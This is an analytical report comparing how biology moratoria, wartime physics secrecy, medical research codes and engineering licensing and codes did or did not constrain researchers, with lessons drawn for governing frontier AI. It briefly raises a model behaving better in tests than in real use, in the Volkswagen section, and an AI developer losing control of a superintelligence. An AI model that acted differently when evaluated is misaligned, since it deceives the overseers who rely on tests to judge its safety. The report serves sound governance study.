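The table applies the five questions for judging a code to each case, with the 2012 pause and the 2026 US policy on viruses in separate rows.

| Case | Whom did it bind? | What did it forbid? | How would anyone notice a breach? | What would follow? | What did obeying cost? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Nobody formally, but biologists complied | The experiments thought most dangerous | Published papers | Disapproval, and later loss of NIH grants | About seven months' delay |
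| H5N1, 2012 | The scientists who joined | Studies of how it spreads between mammals | Published papers | Disapproval | A year's delay in flu research |
| US policy on viruses, 2026 | Scientists and institutions with federal money | Making pathogens more dangerous | Written statements, reviews and audits | Up to five years without funding | Possibly some knowledge useful in a pandemic |
| Heritable editing, 2015 | Nobody formally | Pregnancies with edited embryos | Ethics review, which He evaded | Nothing under the statements, but prison under Chinese law | Very little, since few patients needed it |
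| Mirror life, 2024 | Mainly scientists who rely on public funders | Creating organisms that reproduce | Funders' checks | Loss of funding | Very little |

Public money paid for much of this work, so NIH could act as a gatekeeper and make the Asilomar guidelines binding by refusing to fund research that ignored them. No research funder has that power over frontier AI developers, which pay for their own training runs.

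The two fields differ less in how many laboratories can do the work. Few teams could do the H5N1 experiments, and only a handful of companies can train the most capable AI models. Those companies' data centres are also harder to hide than a small biology laboratory, so a government trying to enforce a limit might find AI developers more easily than virologists.

Once a data centre has been found, violations are harder to detect in AI than in biology, because a biologist who breaks a rule usually wants credit for the result. The flu researchers published their work, and He Jiankui made a video about his. An AI company can profit from a more capable model by using it internally, without telling anyone what it has built. It may take an embedded evaluator to find out what the model can do.

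AI developers also have far more to lose by waiting. Biologists who paused lost time, but most of their rivals waited too, and nobody's income depended on selling the forbidden result. An AI company that held back alone could fall behind its competitors and lose customers and investors. Like mirror life, superintelligence doesn't exist yet, but companies can sell each more capable model on the way to it, whereas a half-finished mirror bacterium has little value of its own. Companies can also sell mirror molecules, but they don't need a living mirror organism to make them.

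The Carnegie Endowment (2025) contrasts mirror bacteria with nuclear weapons, which already existed when experts raised the alarm and which gave countries a strategic advantage. Mirror bacteria appear to offer no substantial benefit. By this comparison, superintelligence is closer to nuclear weapons, since governments expect an advantage from it and many people hope it will cure diseases. Someone who expects these benefits could consistently support every restriction on mirror life and refuse to wait for safer AI.

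Biologists also found it easier to agree about the danger than AI researchers do. The scientists who warned about mirror life could reason from known facts about immune systems, and some of them gave up work they had wanted to do. AI researchers' evidence comes mainly from experiments on current models. It might persuade some developers, but others could reasonably reply that a future system would behave differently.

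Some risks also leave less room for a single failure. He Jiankui's breach harmed the families involved and created genetic changes that the children may pass on, but the research community survived it and governments could strengthen the rules afterwards. Nobody could count on a second chance after a mirror bacterium escaped or a company lost control of a superintelligence. Suppose, hypothetically, that 20 laboratories could do the forbidden work and that each has a 1% chance per year of trying. The chance that none tries in 20 years is 0.99⁴⁰⁰, or about 2%. A norm that nearly everyone respects can therefore be good enough for experiments whose damage people can contain but almost useless for preventing one that must never happen.

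## How well did physicists' secrecy and medical research codes hold?

Biologists who joined a moratorium stopped doing an experiment, whereas the physicists who first worried about an atomic bomb continued their experiments and tried to hide the results from Nazi Germany. They eventually succeeded, but their secrecy mainly protected an American weapons programme. Many medical researchers followed no rules for experiments on people until long after detailed ones had been written.

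### Szilard's attempt at secrecy

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, began thinking about nuclear chain reactions in 1933. If one neutron could break up a nucleus and release two more, those two could break up two more nuclei, and so on. After 80 steps there would be 2⁸⁰ neutrons, about as many as the atoms in half a kilogram of uranium. In 1935 he suggested that physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only with each other. Weart's 1976 history of the episode, *Scientists with a secret*, reports that leading British physicists were unenthusiastic. They thought his chain reaction would not work, and they were right about the versions he then had in mind.

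In December 1938, scientists in Germany discovered that neutrons could split the uranium nucleus, a process called fission. Szilard, by then in New York, urged Enrico Fermi of Columbia University to keep fission research secret, and Fermi replied "Nuts!" Szilard recalled that they both wanted to be conservative, but Fermi thought this meant playing down the unlikely possibility of a chain reaction, while Szilard thought it meant assuming one would happen and taking precautions.

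On 2 February 1939 Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led a rival group in Paris. He warned that publication might have to stop and promised to cable if the Americans agreed on anything. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Joliot, mentioning his own fission research but not secrecy. No cable came, and in March the French published their finding that fission releases neutrons.

The Columbia physicists had found the same thing. They sent their papers to the journal *Physical Review* the day after German troops marched into what remained of Czechoslovakia. Szilard and his friend Edward Teller then talked Fermi into asking the journal to delay them. On 31 March their group sent Paris a proper proposal. Physicists would submit papers as usual, to establish who had made a discovery first, but the journals would not print them until it was safe. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark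 would exchange manuscripts privately. Two prominent British physicists and Niels Bohr agreed, though Bohr doubted that anyone could keep such results secret.

Joliot's group refused for several reasons, which Weart collected from letters and interviews. The French believed in open science and thought a bomb was many years away. They doubted that every laboratory would keep to an unprecedented pact, especially one that seemed to come from two refugees on the fringes of Columbia. If others published first, the group could lose the credit and the money it needed to develop nuclear power. An American news release had also wrongly suggested that the main result was already public. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the American government's 1945 account, instead attributes the refusal to a letter that *Physical Review* had printed before all the Americans had joined.

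Either way, the French doubted that others would comply, and in a stag hunt such doubt is enough to make holding back a bad choice. Weart thinks they might have taken the plan more seriously if Fermi or Bohr had written to them.

On 22 April they published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. The true figure is about 2.5, but the paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was possible. Within weeks, scientists in Britain and Germany had alerted their governments.

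### How American journals came to withhold papers

After war broke out in September 1939, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission. Most scientists in neutral America kept publishing. Szilard asked the government's new uranium committee for help, and suggested paying young physicists who gave up publications that would have advanced their careers. In April 1940 an admiral replied that the physicists could censor themselves.

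By then they were already doing so, paper by paper:

| Finding | What its discoverers did | Why it mattered |
|---|---|---|
| A reactor was probably feasible (Szilard, February 1940) | Withheld it | It would have encouraged reactor research elsewhere |
| Carbon absorbs few neutrons (Anderson and Fermi, spring 1940) | Withheld it, after Fermi lost his temper | Carbon could make a reactor work |
| A reactor could produce a new fissionable element, later called plutonium (Turner, May 1940) | Withheld it | It was the easiest route to a bomb |
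| Uranium turns into neptunium (McMillan and Abelson, June 1940) | Published it | It was the first step towards plutonium, though they had not made the connection |

The neptunium paper drew protests from as far away as Britain. Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, wrote to journal editors and asked them to send any paper on fission to a committee of scientists, which would decide whether it was safe to publish. Physicists whose papers it withheld would get public credit later. The editors agreed. The Smyth Report calls the arrangement "very successful in preventing publication" and stresses that it was voluntary. *Physical Review* published the withheld papers in 1946, according to APS News (2024).

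Breit succeeded where Szilard had failed partly because German troops were by then overrunning France. His plan was also easier to carry out, because he needed the consent of only a few editors in one country, whereas Szilard had needed every laboratory in four countries to trust the others. Since the editors could hold papers back, a physicist who submitted one could no longer break the agreement by accident.

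Physicists' secrecy was voluntary for only a short time. Fermi recalled that it "became compulsory" once the government took an interest in the bomb (quoted in Esposito, 2008, *Fermi at Los Alamos and the early Britain's way to nuclear energy*).

### What the secrecy achieved

Weart's strongest evidence that secrecy mattered is Germany's rejection of carbon for its reactors. A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. The main candidates were graphite, a form of carbon, and heavy water, which was extremely scarce. In January 1941 the German physicist Walther Bothe concluded that carbon absorbed too many neutrons, so Germany turned to heavy water and never had enough. Weart thinks that if Fermi had published his figure for carbon's neutron absorption, it might have changed the course of the war.

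Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024) give reasons to doubt this in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*. Physicists measure absorption as an area, in millibarns, and a larger area means a nucleus is more likely to capture a passing neutron. A German colleague had calculated that a chain reaction was possible only below 7.8 millibarns. Bothe measured 7.5, plus or minus 1, while Fermi had measured 3.0. The modern value is about 3.2, but Park and colleagues think Fermi got close to it by mistake, because his graphite was impure too.

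Bothe's graphite contained boron, which strongly absorbs neutrons. The Americans solved the same problem in 1942 with a very pure petroleum coke from Pennsylvania and the highest production priority of the war. Germany did not have enough coke even to make steel. When the German army reviewed the research in February 1942, it knew about the boron but judged that nobody could make purer carbon in practice.

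Fermi's figure might have led Bothe to suspect an impurity sooner. But Wilhelm Hanle, another German physicist, found the boron within about three months anyway, and Germany still lacked the coke it needed. The secrecy therefore probably did no more than delay Germany. The physicist Rudolf Peierls, quoted in *The Beginning of the Nuclear Age* (2020), gives another reason for Germany's failure. German scientists never carefully estimated how much material a bomb needed, so they tended to overestimate the size of the weapon.

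Secrecy did even less to stop the Soviet Union. In 1942 the physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals no longer carried papers on fission, guessed why, and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet programme. The spy Klaus Fuchs later passed on details of the bomb's design, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. Physics Today's *A tale of openness and secrecy* reports that, after the war, the scientists who founded what became the Federation of American Scientists argued that there was "no secret to be kept". Soviet physicists could discover the same facts about nature, so secrecy could only delay them slightly.

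Szilard wanted secrecy to keep results from Hitler, not to prevent the bomb, and he also enlisted Albert Einstein to urge President Roosevelt to support uranium research. The secrecy may have prolonged the race, because both sides hid their work and each had to assume that the other might be close to a bomb. In 1942 the German army handed its project to a civilian ministry because it did not expect the project to decide the war. The Americans did not know this, and they were beginning a huge effort to build the bomb before Germany did.

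### Rotblat and the Franck Report

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, joined the Manhattan Project in 1944 because he thought only an Allied bomb could deter Hitler from using one. By the end of that year it was clear Germany had no bomb, and he left. In *Retrospective*, Holdren calls him the only scientist to leave the project on moral grounds.

His departure had no visible effect on the bomb. In an interview described by the online archive Digital Commonwealth, he said that the American authorities nearly stopped him from leaving and told him not to discuss his reasons. According to his 1985 essay, quoted in the blog post *Rotblat* (2009), they had also compiled a thick dossier accusing him of spying. His colleagues therefore could not weigh his argument, although many of them had also lost their reason for joining. Rotblat had more influence after the war, when he helped found the Pugwash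 conferences, which brought together scientists from both sides of the Cold War. He and Pugwash shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995.

Other scientists stayed on the project and objected from the inside. In June 1945 a committee of seven at its Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, led by James Franck, wrote the *Report of the Committee on Political and Social Problems*, now known as the Franck Report. It warned that the United States could not keep the bomb to itself for more than a few years, and that an arms race was certain without effective international control. The committee wanted the United States to demonstrate the bomb in an uninhabited area instead of dropping it on Japan without warning.

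The government sought advice from four senior physicists, Arthur Compton, Ernest Lawrence, Robert Oppenheimer and Fermi. They wrote in *Science Panel's Report to the Interim Committee* that they saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". They added that scientists had no special competence in political or military problems. The committee advising on the bomb agreed with them on 21 June, according to a government history from OSTI, the US Energy Department's information office. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, may never have seen the Franck Report, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017).

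The report did not affect the bombing of Hiroshima, but its forecast was good. The Soviet test came four years later, and governments never agreed on international control. Eugene Rabinowitch, the report's main author, later co-founded the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, and former project scientists successfully lobbied for civilian control of atomic energy in America. Oppenheimer also changed his position. *The atomic bomb* (2026) recounts that he opposed the rapid development of the hydrogen bomb in 1949 and 1950. President Truman ordered it anyway. By then the government employed many people who could build such weapons, so it did not need the objectors to agree.

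### Medical rules that few people enforced

In the winter of 1929–30, doctors in the German town of Lübeck gave 251 newborns a tuberculosis vaccine that a laboratory had contaminated with live tuberculosis bacteria. According to *Why Human Subjects Research Protection Is Important*, 72 of them died. In February 1931, the disaster led the German government to issue guidelines for experiments on people.

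The guidelines were strict even by later standards. Doctors had to test a treatment on animals first, weigh its risks against its benefits and keep written records. They had to give patients relevant information before getting their clear consent, and could not exploit poverty to recruit people. *Die Genese des Informed Consent im Kontext der medizinischen Forschungsethik 1900–1931* (Moll and Krischel, 2023) argues that, by considering social conditions, the guidelines went further than the Nuremberg Code or the first version of the Declaration of Helsinki.

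The guidelines also remained formally valid until 1945, but the government that should have enforced them was running the concentration camps where Nazi doctors carried out often murderous experiments on prisoners.

Even before the Nazis, German doctors had little to fear from breaking such rules. In the 1890s Albert Neisser injected women and girls with an experimental syphilis serum without their informed consent, and some later developed the disease. After press reports and a parliamentary debate, a disciplinary court fined him 300 marks, and in 1900 Prussia began to require consent for non-therapeutic research. Neisser later became a full professor. Paul Ehrlich, another famous researcher, later had a syphilis drug tested on several hundred patients without asking them.

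After the war, an American court at Nuremberg tried 23 people, most of them doctors, for the experiments in the camps. Leo Alexander, a doctor who worked with the prosecution, drafted six requirements for legitimate research. The judges expanded them to ten in their verdict of August 1947, according to *Contextualizing Contemporary Research Ethics Policies and Practices in Significant Historical Events*. The ten requirements are now known as the Nuremberg Code, and the first makes voluntary consent essential.

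The court could punish the defendants but had no authority over later researchers. Moll and Krischel judge that the code had little effect on research worldwide. Many American doctors considered it a rule for Nazis that their own hospitals didn't need. In 1964 the World Medical Association, which represents doctors, adopted the Declaration of Helsinki. The declaration had the advantage of coming from the profession, but it did not require researchers to consult an ethics committee until 1975.

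### Which step changed practice?

Henry Beecher, an anaesthetist at Harvard, showed in 1966 how little the codes had achieved. His paper *Ethics and Clinical Research* described 22 studies he considered unethical, many from leading American institutions. In one, doctors injected live cancer cells into elderly patients without telling them what the injections contained. In another, they deliberately infected children with hepatitis at a home for the mentally disabled. Beecher had started with 50 examples, and only two mentioned consent. He chose them because he thought they were unethical, so they do not show how common such research was. But researchers had published these studies in medical journals, apparently without expecting trouble.

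Beecher named none of the researchers. He thought a conscientious investigator was a better safeguard than any rule, which is strange given his evidence.

The Tuskegee study is an even stronger argument against relying on conscience. From 1932 the US Public Health Service observed about 400 Black men in Alabama who had syphilis, without treating the disease. Its doctors misled the men about their condition and kept penicillin from them after it became the standard cure. They published their results for decades. Peter Buxtun, who worked for the service, began objecting in 1966, but a government panel decided in 1969 to continue the study. He eventually told a journalist, whose story appeared in July 1972, and the government ended the study within months.

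Since 1966, the service had required committee review of research it funded, but its own study continued until a newspaper article stopped it.

In 1974 Congress passed the National Research Act, which required any institution that wanted federal grants for research on people to have a review board. Boards soon became a normal part of American universities and hospitals. The government has also used its control of funding to enforce the rules. In 2001, after a healthy volunteer died in an asthma study at Johns Hopkins University, federal officials suspended nearly all of the university's federally funded research on people for several days.

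It is hard to say how much of the improvement came from the law, because lawsuits, journalism and a growing belief in patients' rights were changing medicine at the same time. The effect of a later rule is clearer. As a University of Oxford guide to professional codes explains, medical journals began refusing to publish trials that researchers had not registered in advance, so that companies could not hide bad results. When leading journals introduced this rule in 2005, researchers who had ignored earlier requests to register complied, and the number of trials on the main American registry rose from about 13,000 to about 23,000 in five months.

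### What review boards miss

Boards mostly judge a written plan, which can leave out important facts. The Johns Hopkins board approved the fatal study without learning of older reports that the chemical could damage the lungs. In 2009 congressional investigators made up a surgical gel and a company to sell it, then asked commercial boards to approve a trial on people. One of the three boards agreed. Commercial boards depend on fees from the companies whose research they judge, and an AI auditor might depend on the companies it audits in the same way.

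The boards' coverage also has gaps. American law generally does not require a company to have a board if it takes no federal money and is not testing a medical product. In 2012 Facebook changed what nearly 700,000 users saw in order to study their moods, without asking a board for approval first. Moll and Krischel report signs that some surgeons still try new operations without consulting an ethics committee or properly telling patients that the method is new. They also note the opposite complaint, that research is now overregulated.

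Federal rules tell boards to consider the risks to a study's participants but deliberately leave out the possible long-range effects of applying its findings, which is the most important omission for AI. A board could therefore reject a flu study that endangered its volunteers and approve one whose findings would show terrorists how to make a virus more contagious. Stanford created its ethics and society review for AI grants partly to fill this gap.

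### Codes against weapons

Scientists have also written codes to keep their work out of weapons. In 2015 a group of chemists from many countries drew up the Hague Ethical Guidelines, with support from the organisation that enforces the treaty against chemical weapons. The guidelines call for chemistry to benefit humanity and cover subjects such as teaching, safety and accountability. In 2021 Chinese and American universities developed the Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines with an international network of science academies. These guidelines give ten principles for biologists, which governments and institutions are meant to adapt into their own codes.

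Neither set of guidelines creates a body that can hear complaints or punish anyone. They can help a well-meaning scientist notice that her work could be misused, and the Tianjin guidelines show that Chinese and American experts can agree on a text even when relations between their governments are poor. But they cannot stop a government that has decided to build a weapon.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and was one of the treaty's official depositaries. Soon afterwards it greatly expanded its biological weapons programme, partly under the cover of Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation that employed thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The government blamed the deaths on contaminated meat. Outsiders learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist defected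 in 1989, and Russia admitted to it in 1992.

The scientists in this programme lacked a way to refuse more than they lacked a code of ethics. Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat official who later moved to America, recalled that he and his colleagues believed the United States was cheating too, though President Nixon had ended the American programme in 1969. The treaty provided for no inspections, so neither government could prove to the other that it was complying. Negotiators spent years on a system of inspections, but the United States rejected their draft in 2001.

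The 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention, by comparison, has permanent inspectors. By 2023 they had confirmed the destruction of every stockpile that its members had declared. Inspections made cheating harder, but Syria still used chemical weapons after joining.

### How far the lessons apply to AI

AI companies already keep many of their methods secret for commercial reasons. A system like Breit's could stop them from publishing a discovery that would make recursive self-improvement much faster. But the company that made it could still use it, and secrecy would make it harder for outsiders to object, as it did when physicists studied whether a bomb might ignite the atmosphere. Withholding the method but telling regulators about the danger would make more sense. Even this might gain little time if rivals were close to the same discovery, as the Paris and Columbia groups were in 1939.

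The Manhattan Project suggests that a race can outlast the reason for it. A company that says it is racing a less careful rival, or a government that says it is racing China, needs a reliable way to tell whether its rival is still racing. It also needs to decide beforehand what it would do if the rival stopped, because by 1944 the Manhattan Project had become hard to stop. The analogy is weaker for individual researchers. Rotblat left a secret military project in wartime and had to keep quiet, while Jacob Coxon left a private company and reached millions of people within days. If governments took over AGI development and classified it, researchers who quit would be closer to Rotblat's position.

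Medicine gives the best evidence that enforcement can change researchers' behaviour, but that enforcement, like the NIH rules for biologists, depended on gatekeepers that frontier AI developers do not need. Medical reform also usually followed a scandal with publicly visible victims, whereas a loss of control over AI might leave no time for reform. Giving each AI company a medical-style review board would not be enough either, because such a board would normally consider only the risks to research subjects.

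## Do professional codes change what engineers and programmers do?

A code of conduct has more force if breaking it can end someone's career. Some American engineers need a state licence to do their work, and a state board can take it away for breaking the code. Most programmers need no licence, so they can usually ignore their profession's code without losing the right to practise.

### The Hyatt Regency walkways

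On 17 July 1981, two walkways hanging above the lobby of the Hyatt Regency Hotel in Kansas City collapsed, killing 114 people and injuring at least 186. The hotel had been open for about a year (Hoke, 2007). In *Duncan v. Missouri Board for Architects, Professional Engineers & Land Surveyors* (1988), the Missouri Court of Appeals described what the engineers had done wrong.

In the original design, steel rods ran from the ceiling through the fourth-floor walkway to the second-floor one, supporting each separately. The company that made the steelwork had trouble with this design and suggested using two sets of rods, with the lower walkway hanging from the upper one. If the two walkways were equally loaded, the second design doubled the load on the fourth-floor connections, because they had to carry both walkways.

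Daniel Duncan, the project engineer, approved the change without doing the calculations needed to show it was safe. When a technician asked about it, he replied that it was "basically the same as the one rod concept". Even the connections in the original drawings did not meet the city's building code.

The engineers had another chance to find the fault. After the atrium roof collapsed during construction, the owner paid them extra to check the design of the whole atrium. Duncan's superior, Jack Gillum, promised to personally look at every connection in the hotel. The engineers checked only the roof steel but reported that the walkways were satisfactory.

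The state board voted unanimously in January 1986 to revoke both men's licences, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Engineers in Skywalk Collapse Appeal for Return of Licenses*. The appeal court upheld the decision in 1988. It held that Gillum became responsible for the whole structural project, including Duncan's mistakes, when he put his seal on the drawings. The engineers argued that it was customary to let the steel company design such connections, but the court ruled that custom could not override the law. It also held that the board could have punished them even if the walkways had never fallen, because they failed in their duty as soon as the unsafe design went into the building.

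The court also rejected the engineers' complaint that "gross negligence" was too vague a term to punish anyone for. The commission that heard the case had defined the term as conscious indifference to a professional duty, and had spent 27 days on the evidence. The codes for AI researchers are just as vague, but no comparable body exists to decide what they mean in a particular case.

Licensing didn't prevent the deaths at the Hyatt, and the board took four and a half years to act. The main benefit of licensing must come from making other engineers more careful, which is hard to measure because nobody records the collapses that engineers prevent by rechecking their calculations. The penalty was severe, though, and it extended beyond Missouri. The Wisconsin Examining Board of Architects, Professional Engineers, Designers, and Land Surveyors (1988) accepted the surrender of Gillum's registration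 in that state.

The court's ruling that a board need not wait for a disaster before acting would matter most for superintelligence, because humanity might not survive the first disaster. A board with the same power over AI could punish a developer for skipping a safety test even if the model turned out to be harmless.

### Challenger

Six days after the Missouri board's decision, the space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch and all seven astronauts died. The company Morton Thiokol had built the shuttle's booster rockets in sections, with rubber O-rings to seal the joints. The evening before the launch, Thiokol's engineers warned that cold would make the rings stiffer and slower to seal. The coldest previous launch had been at 53°F (12°C), and the forecast for the next morning was about 26°F (−3°C).

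The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident reconstructed that evening from the participants' testimony. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice-president for engineering, recommended against launching below 53°F. A NASA manager said he was "appalled" by the recommendation but would not launch against Thiokol's advice, which gave the company something close to a veto.

Thiokol's staff then left the conference call to talk privately. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, kept arguing against the launch until they realised that nobody was listening. Jerry Mason, a senior vice-president, told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and Lund changed his mind. Boisjoly writes in the Online Ethics Center's *A Management Decision Overrides a Recommendation Not to Launch* that only the four senior executives had a vote.

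The engineers' evidence was worrying but inconclusive. Hot gas had leaked past a seal most badly on the coldest flight, but some had also leaked on a flight at 75°F (24°C), and Boisjoly could not quantify the danger. The decision therefore depended largely on which side had to prove its case. Thiokol normally had to show NASA that its rocket was ready to fly. Lund testified that this was reversed that evening: "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready." Nobody could prove that the seals would fail. The same reversal could easily happen at an AI company, because its safety researchers may have good reasons to distrust a model but no proof that it is dangerous.

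American engineers already had codes that put public safety first. In 1912, the American Institute of Electrical Engineers still told its members to treat protecting a client's or employer's interests as their first professional obligation. But by 1977, one code required engineers to "hold paramount the safety, health and welfare of the public", and most of the major engineering societies later adopted that code at least in part.

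*Engineering Codes of Ethics* (Luegenbiehl and Davis, 1992) describes such a code as a kind of contract among engineers and explains how it could have helped Lund. An employer can treat one engineer's refusal as a personal quirk and give the job to someone else. But if all engineers put safety first, the replacement will refuse too. Lund could then have told Mason that a company that wanted a manager's judgment should not have hired an engineer.

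This is a good answer to the argument that refusing is pointless because someone else will do the work. But it works only if most engineers follow the code, as Luegenbiehl and Davis acknowledge. Otherwise the engineer who refuses loses her job. They take the engineers' unanimous advice against the launch as a sign that the code described what engineers really did. But the engineers might have given the same advice without a code, since seven lives were at stake.

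The codes were also unclear about Lund's situation. Luegenbiehl and Davis point out that the astronauts worked for Thiokol's customer, so it was debatable whether they counted as "the public". An earlier code, from 1954, had told engineers to guard against danger to "life, limb or property" and would have made his duty clearer. No one was likely to punish Lund for breaking a code either. Engineering societies rarely enforced their codes, and most engineers had no licence to lose because nearly every state exempted company and federal employees from needing one. Lund was under pressure from his boss and his company's customer, and his profession put little pressure on him the other way.

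Even so, the engineers came close to stopping the launch. They had persuaded Lund at first, and NASA's managers were unwilling to go ahead without Thiokol's approval. The senior officials who made the final decision never heard about the objections, and the commission thought it "highly unlikely" that they would have launched if they had known all the facts. A direct way to reach those officials might have helped Boisjoly more than a better code.

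### Volkswagen's emissions software

Volkswagen's engineers had much less doubt about what was wrong. In 2006 they realised that a new diesel engine could not meet American pollution limits. One of them, James Liang, later admitted that he and his colleagues had designed software to recognise when a car was in an official emissions test (The Register, 2016). The car met the limits during the test but exceeded them on the road.

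Some engineers objected in 2006 and again in 2007. According to Autocar, their managers overruled them, and one told staff, in effect, not to get caught. *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) notes that the engineers did not report their concerns to the authorities, and cites an estimate that the extra pollution caused 59 early deaths in the United States.

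Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the deception when they found that the cars' emissions on the road did not match the test results. Volkswagen admitted to the software in September 2015. In March 2017 it pleaded guilty in a case covering nearly 600,000 vehicles and agreed to pay $4.3 billion in penalties, the Los Angeles Times (2017) reported. In its plea agreement with the US Department of Justice, the company accepted legal responsibility for its employees' actions.

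The engineers who objected already knew that cheating was wrong. They might have needed a code to help them refuse to write the software, or protection if they reported it, but they had neither. Internal objections failed to stop the scheme, which lasted about nine years until outside measurements exposed it. AI developers face a similar problem if a model behaves better in tests than in use, though this could happen without anyone programming the deception.

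### Why most software engineers have no licence

American states require licences mainly from engineers who offer their services directly to the public or approve designs for structures such as buildings and roads. In 2001, about 40% of civil engineers were licensed, compared with 10% of electrical engineers. *Should Software Engineers Be Licensed?*, which gives these figures, explains why the leaders of an ACM task force opposed licensing for people who work on safety-critical software. They found that virtually everyone who wrote such software worked for a company or the government and would have been exempt.

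Texas began to license software engineers in 1998 and asked the ACM and another computing society to help set an examination. The ACM's council stated its opposition to licensing in May 1999, and a year later the ACM withdrew from the two societies' joint committee. ACM (2002) gave two main reasons. The first was that candidates would have to learn subjects with little relevance to software, such as fluid mechanics and thermodynamics. The second was that the public would take a licence as a guarantee that its holder could produce reliable software, and knowledge in the field was not yet good enough to support that guarantee.

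The syllabus could have changed, but the lack of knowledge was a more serious obstacle. That obstacle would be greater for an examination on aligning a superintelligence, because nobody yet knows the answers.

The task force also asked who would need a licence, since a large program involves designers, coders, testers and managers. Its own account of building work suggests a solution, since only the engineer who authorises the plans for a bridge must have a licence, however many people help to design it.

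The task force also objected that licensed programmers could face malpractice suits, which courts had refused to allow partly because software engineering was not a licensed profession. It worried that juries and insurers would decide what counted as good practice, and noted that insurance cost as much as $50,000 a year in some professions. This concern is reasonable, but it also shows that the profession had an interest in avoiding licences, even though the risk of being sued can help make engineers careful.

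Supporters of licensing continued without the ACM, and a national examination in software engineering opened in 2013. Only 81 candidates took it in the first five sittings, and NCEES, the council that runs American engineering examinations, decided to end it after April 2019. In April 2017, 15 people took it for the first time, while 317 took the chemical engineering examination, according to *NCEES Ends Software Engineering PE Exam* (2018) by the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), which had helped to develop the software examination.

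Part of the reason, IEEE-USA explained, was that candidates first had to pass a general engineering examination, and many competent software engineers did not have the right background for it. Tim Miller of NCEES also told the NSPE that it was hard to attract candidates when state boards were not regulating the work. Few programmers had a reason to study for a licence that no employer or law required. Software engineers who want a licence can still take the computer engineering examination.

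### An experiment with the ACM code

For most programmers, then, a code has to work without licensing to enforce it. McNamara and colleagues tested whether the ACM code affects what people say they would do. They recruited 63 students from a software engineering course and 105 professional developers with at least five years' experience. Each participant imagined having just joined a company as its lead developer.

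The researchers randomly divided the participants into two groups. They told one group that the company's culture rested on strong ethical standards, and the other that it rested on the ACM code, which they showed in a short version with a link to the full text. Everyone then considered 11 dilemmas about subjects such as user data, honesty to customers and the duty to report a problem. For each dilemma, they could choose one of two actions or answer that they were unsure.

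The researchers found no statistically significant difference on any dilemma for either students or professionals. The result was the same when they excluded two students who might not have read the code properly. They did not track whether the professionals had read the code.

Two of the dilemmas resembled famous cases. One was about software that cheats a test, as Volkswagen's did. The other was about taking work data home, and resembled the case of an engineer who left the self-driving car company Waymo with some of its code. The table shows how many participants chose the worse action.

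| Action | Participants | Shown the code | Not shown the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write software that evades a test | Students | 5 of 29 (17%) | 7 of 34 (21%) |
| Write software that evades a test | Professionals | 21 of 49 (43%) | 21 of 56 (38%) |
| Copy work data to a personal drive | Students | 0 of 29 (0%) | 1 of 34 (3%) |
| Copy work data to a personal drive | Professionals | 5 of 49 (10%) | 6 of 56 (11%) |

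Four in ten professionals were willing to write the cheating software, although 100 of the 105 had said that ethical behaviour was probably or definitely important for success in an organisation. Those who had seen the code were five percentage points more willing, but that difference could easily be chance. With groups this small, the code's effect could plausibly be anything from making professionals about 13 points less willing to making them 24 points more willing.

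The clearest sign of a possible effect came from a dilemma about intellectual property. Among professionals, 71% of those who saw the code chose the first answer, compared with 50% of those who did not. If the code had no effect, a difference at least this large would appear about 2% of the time (p ≈ .02), which would count as significant in a single test. But with 11 independent tests, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹¹, or about 43%. McNamara and colleagues therefore applied a stricter standard, which this difference did not meet.

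The experiment is good evidence that reading the ACM code has no dramatic effect on stated choices, but it could have missed a moderate one. On a dilemma that divided the professionals evenly, it had an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the code changed the answers of at least about 27 in every 100. Everyone had also heard that the company cared about ethics, so the experiment measured what the code adds to that general statement. The code may add more in a workplace where nobody mentions ethics.

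After the dilemmas, the researchers asked whether participants had recognised any news stories. None of the 19 students who mentioned the Volkswagen scandal had been willing to write the cheating software. Students who did not mention it were more willing (p = .013). McNamara and colleagues suggest that stories about real consequences might influence developers more than a code does.

The idea is promising, but the evidence for it is weak. Anandayuvaraj (2022), in *Does ACM's code of ethics change ethical decision making in software development?*, calls the sample very small. The students were also not randomly assigned to learn about the story, and those who follow the news may already care more about pollution or fraud. Only one professional mentioned Volkswagen, so the researchers could not check whether the pattern held among professional software developers.

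The NSPE's *Can a Code of Ethics Influence Ethical Decision Making In Software Engineering?* (2019) concludes from this experiment that having a code is not enough. But the experiment didn't compare a code on its own with one that an employer or a licensing board enforces, a comparison that other research makes.

### Codes with and without enforcement

Earlier experiments on codes of ethics had mixed results. McNamara and colleagues list six studies of simulated or reported decisions in which people with a code behaved better and two that found no significant effect. They modelled their own study on one of those two, which looked at business students. In another study, Susan Harrington found that codes did little to stop employees from misusing computers, and that it mattered more whether people denied responsibility for their actions.

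Kish-Gephart, Harrison and Treviño combined about 30 years of research on unethical choices at work in a 2010 meta-analysis, *Bad Apples, Bad Cases, and Bad Barrels*. Once they accounted for other features of the workplace, merely having a code had no detectable effect, but employees who thought their organisation enforced its code made fewer unethical choices. This fits the effect of the journals' registration rule on medical trials.

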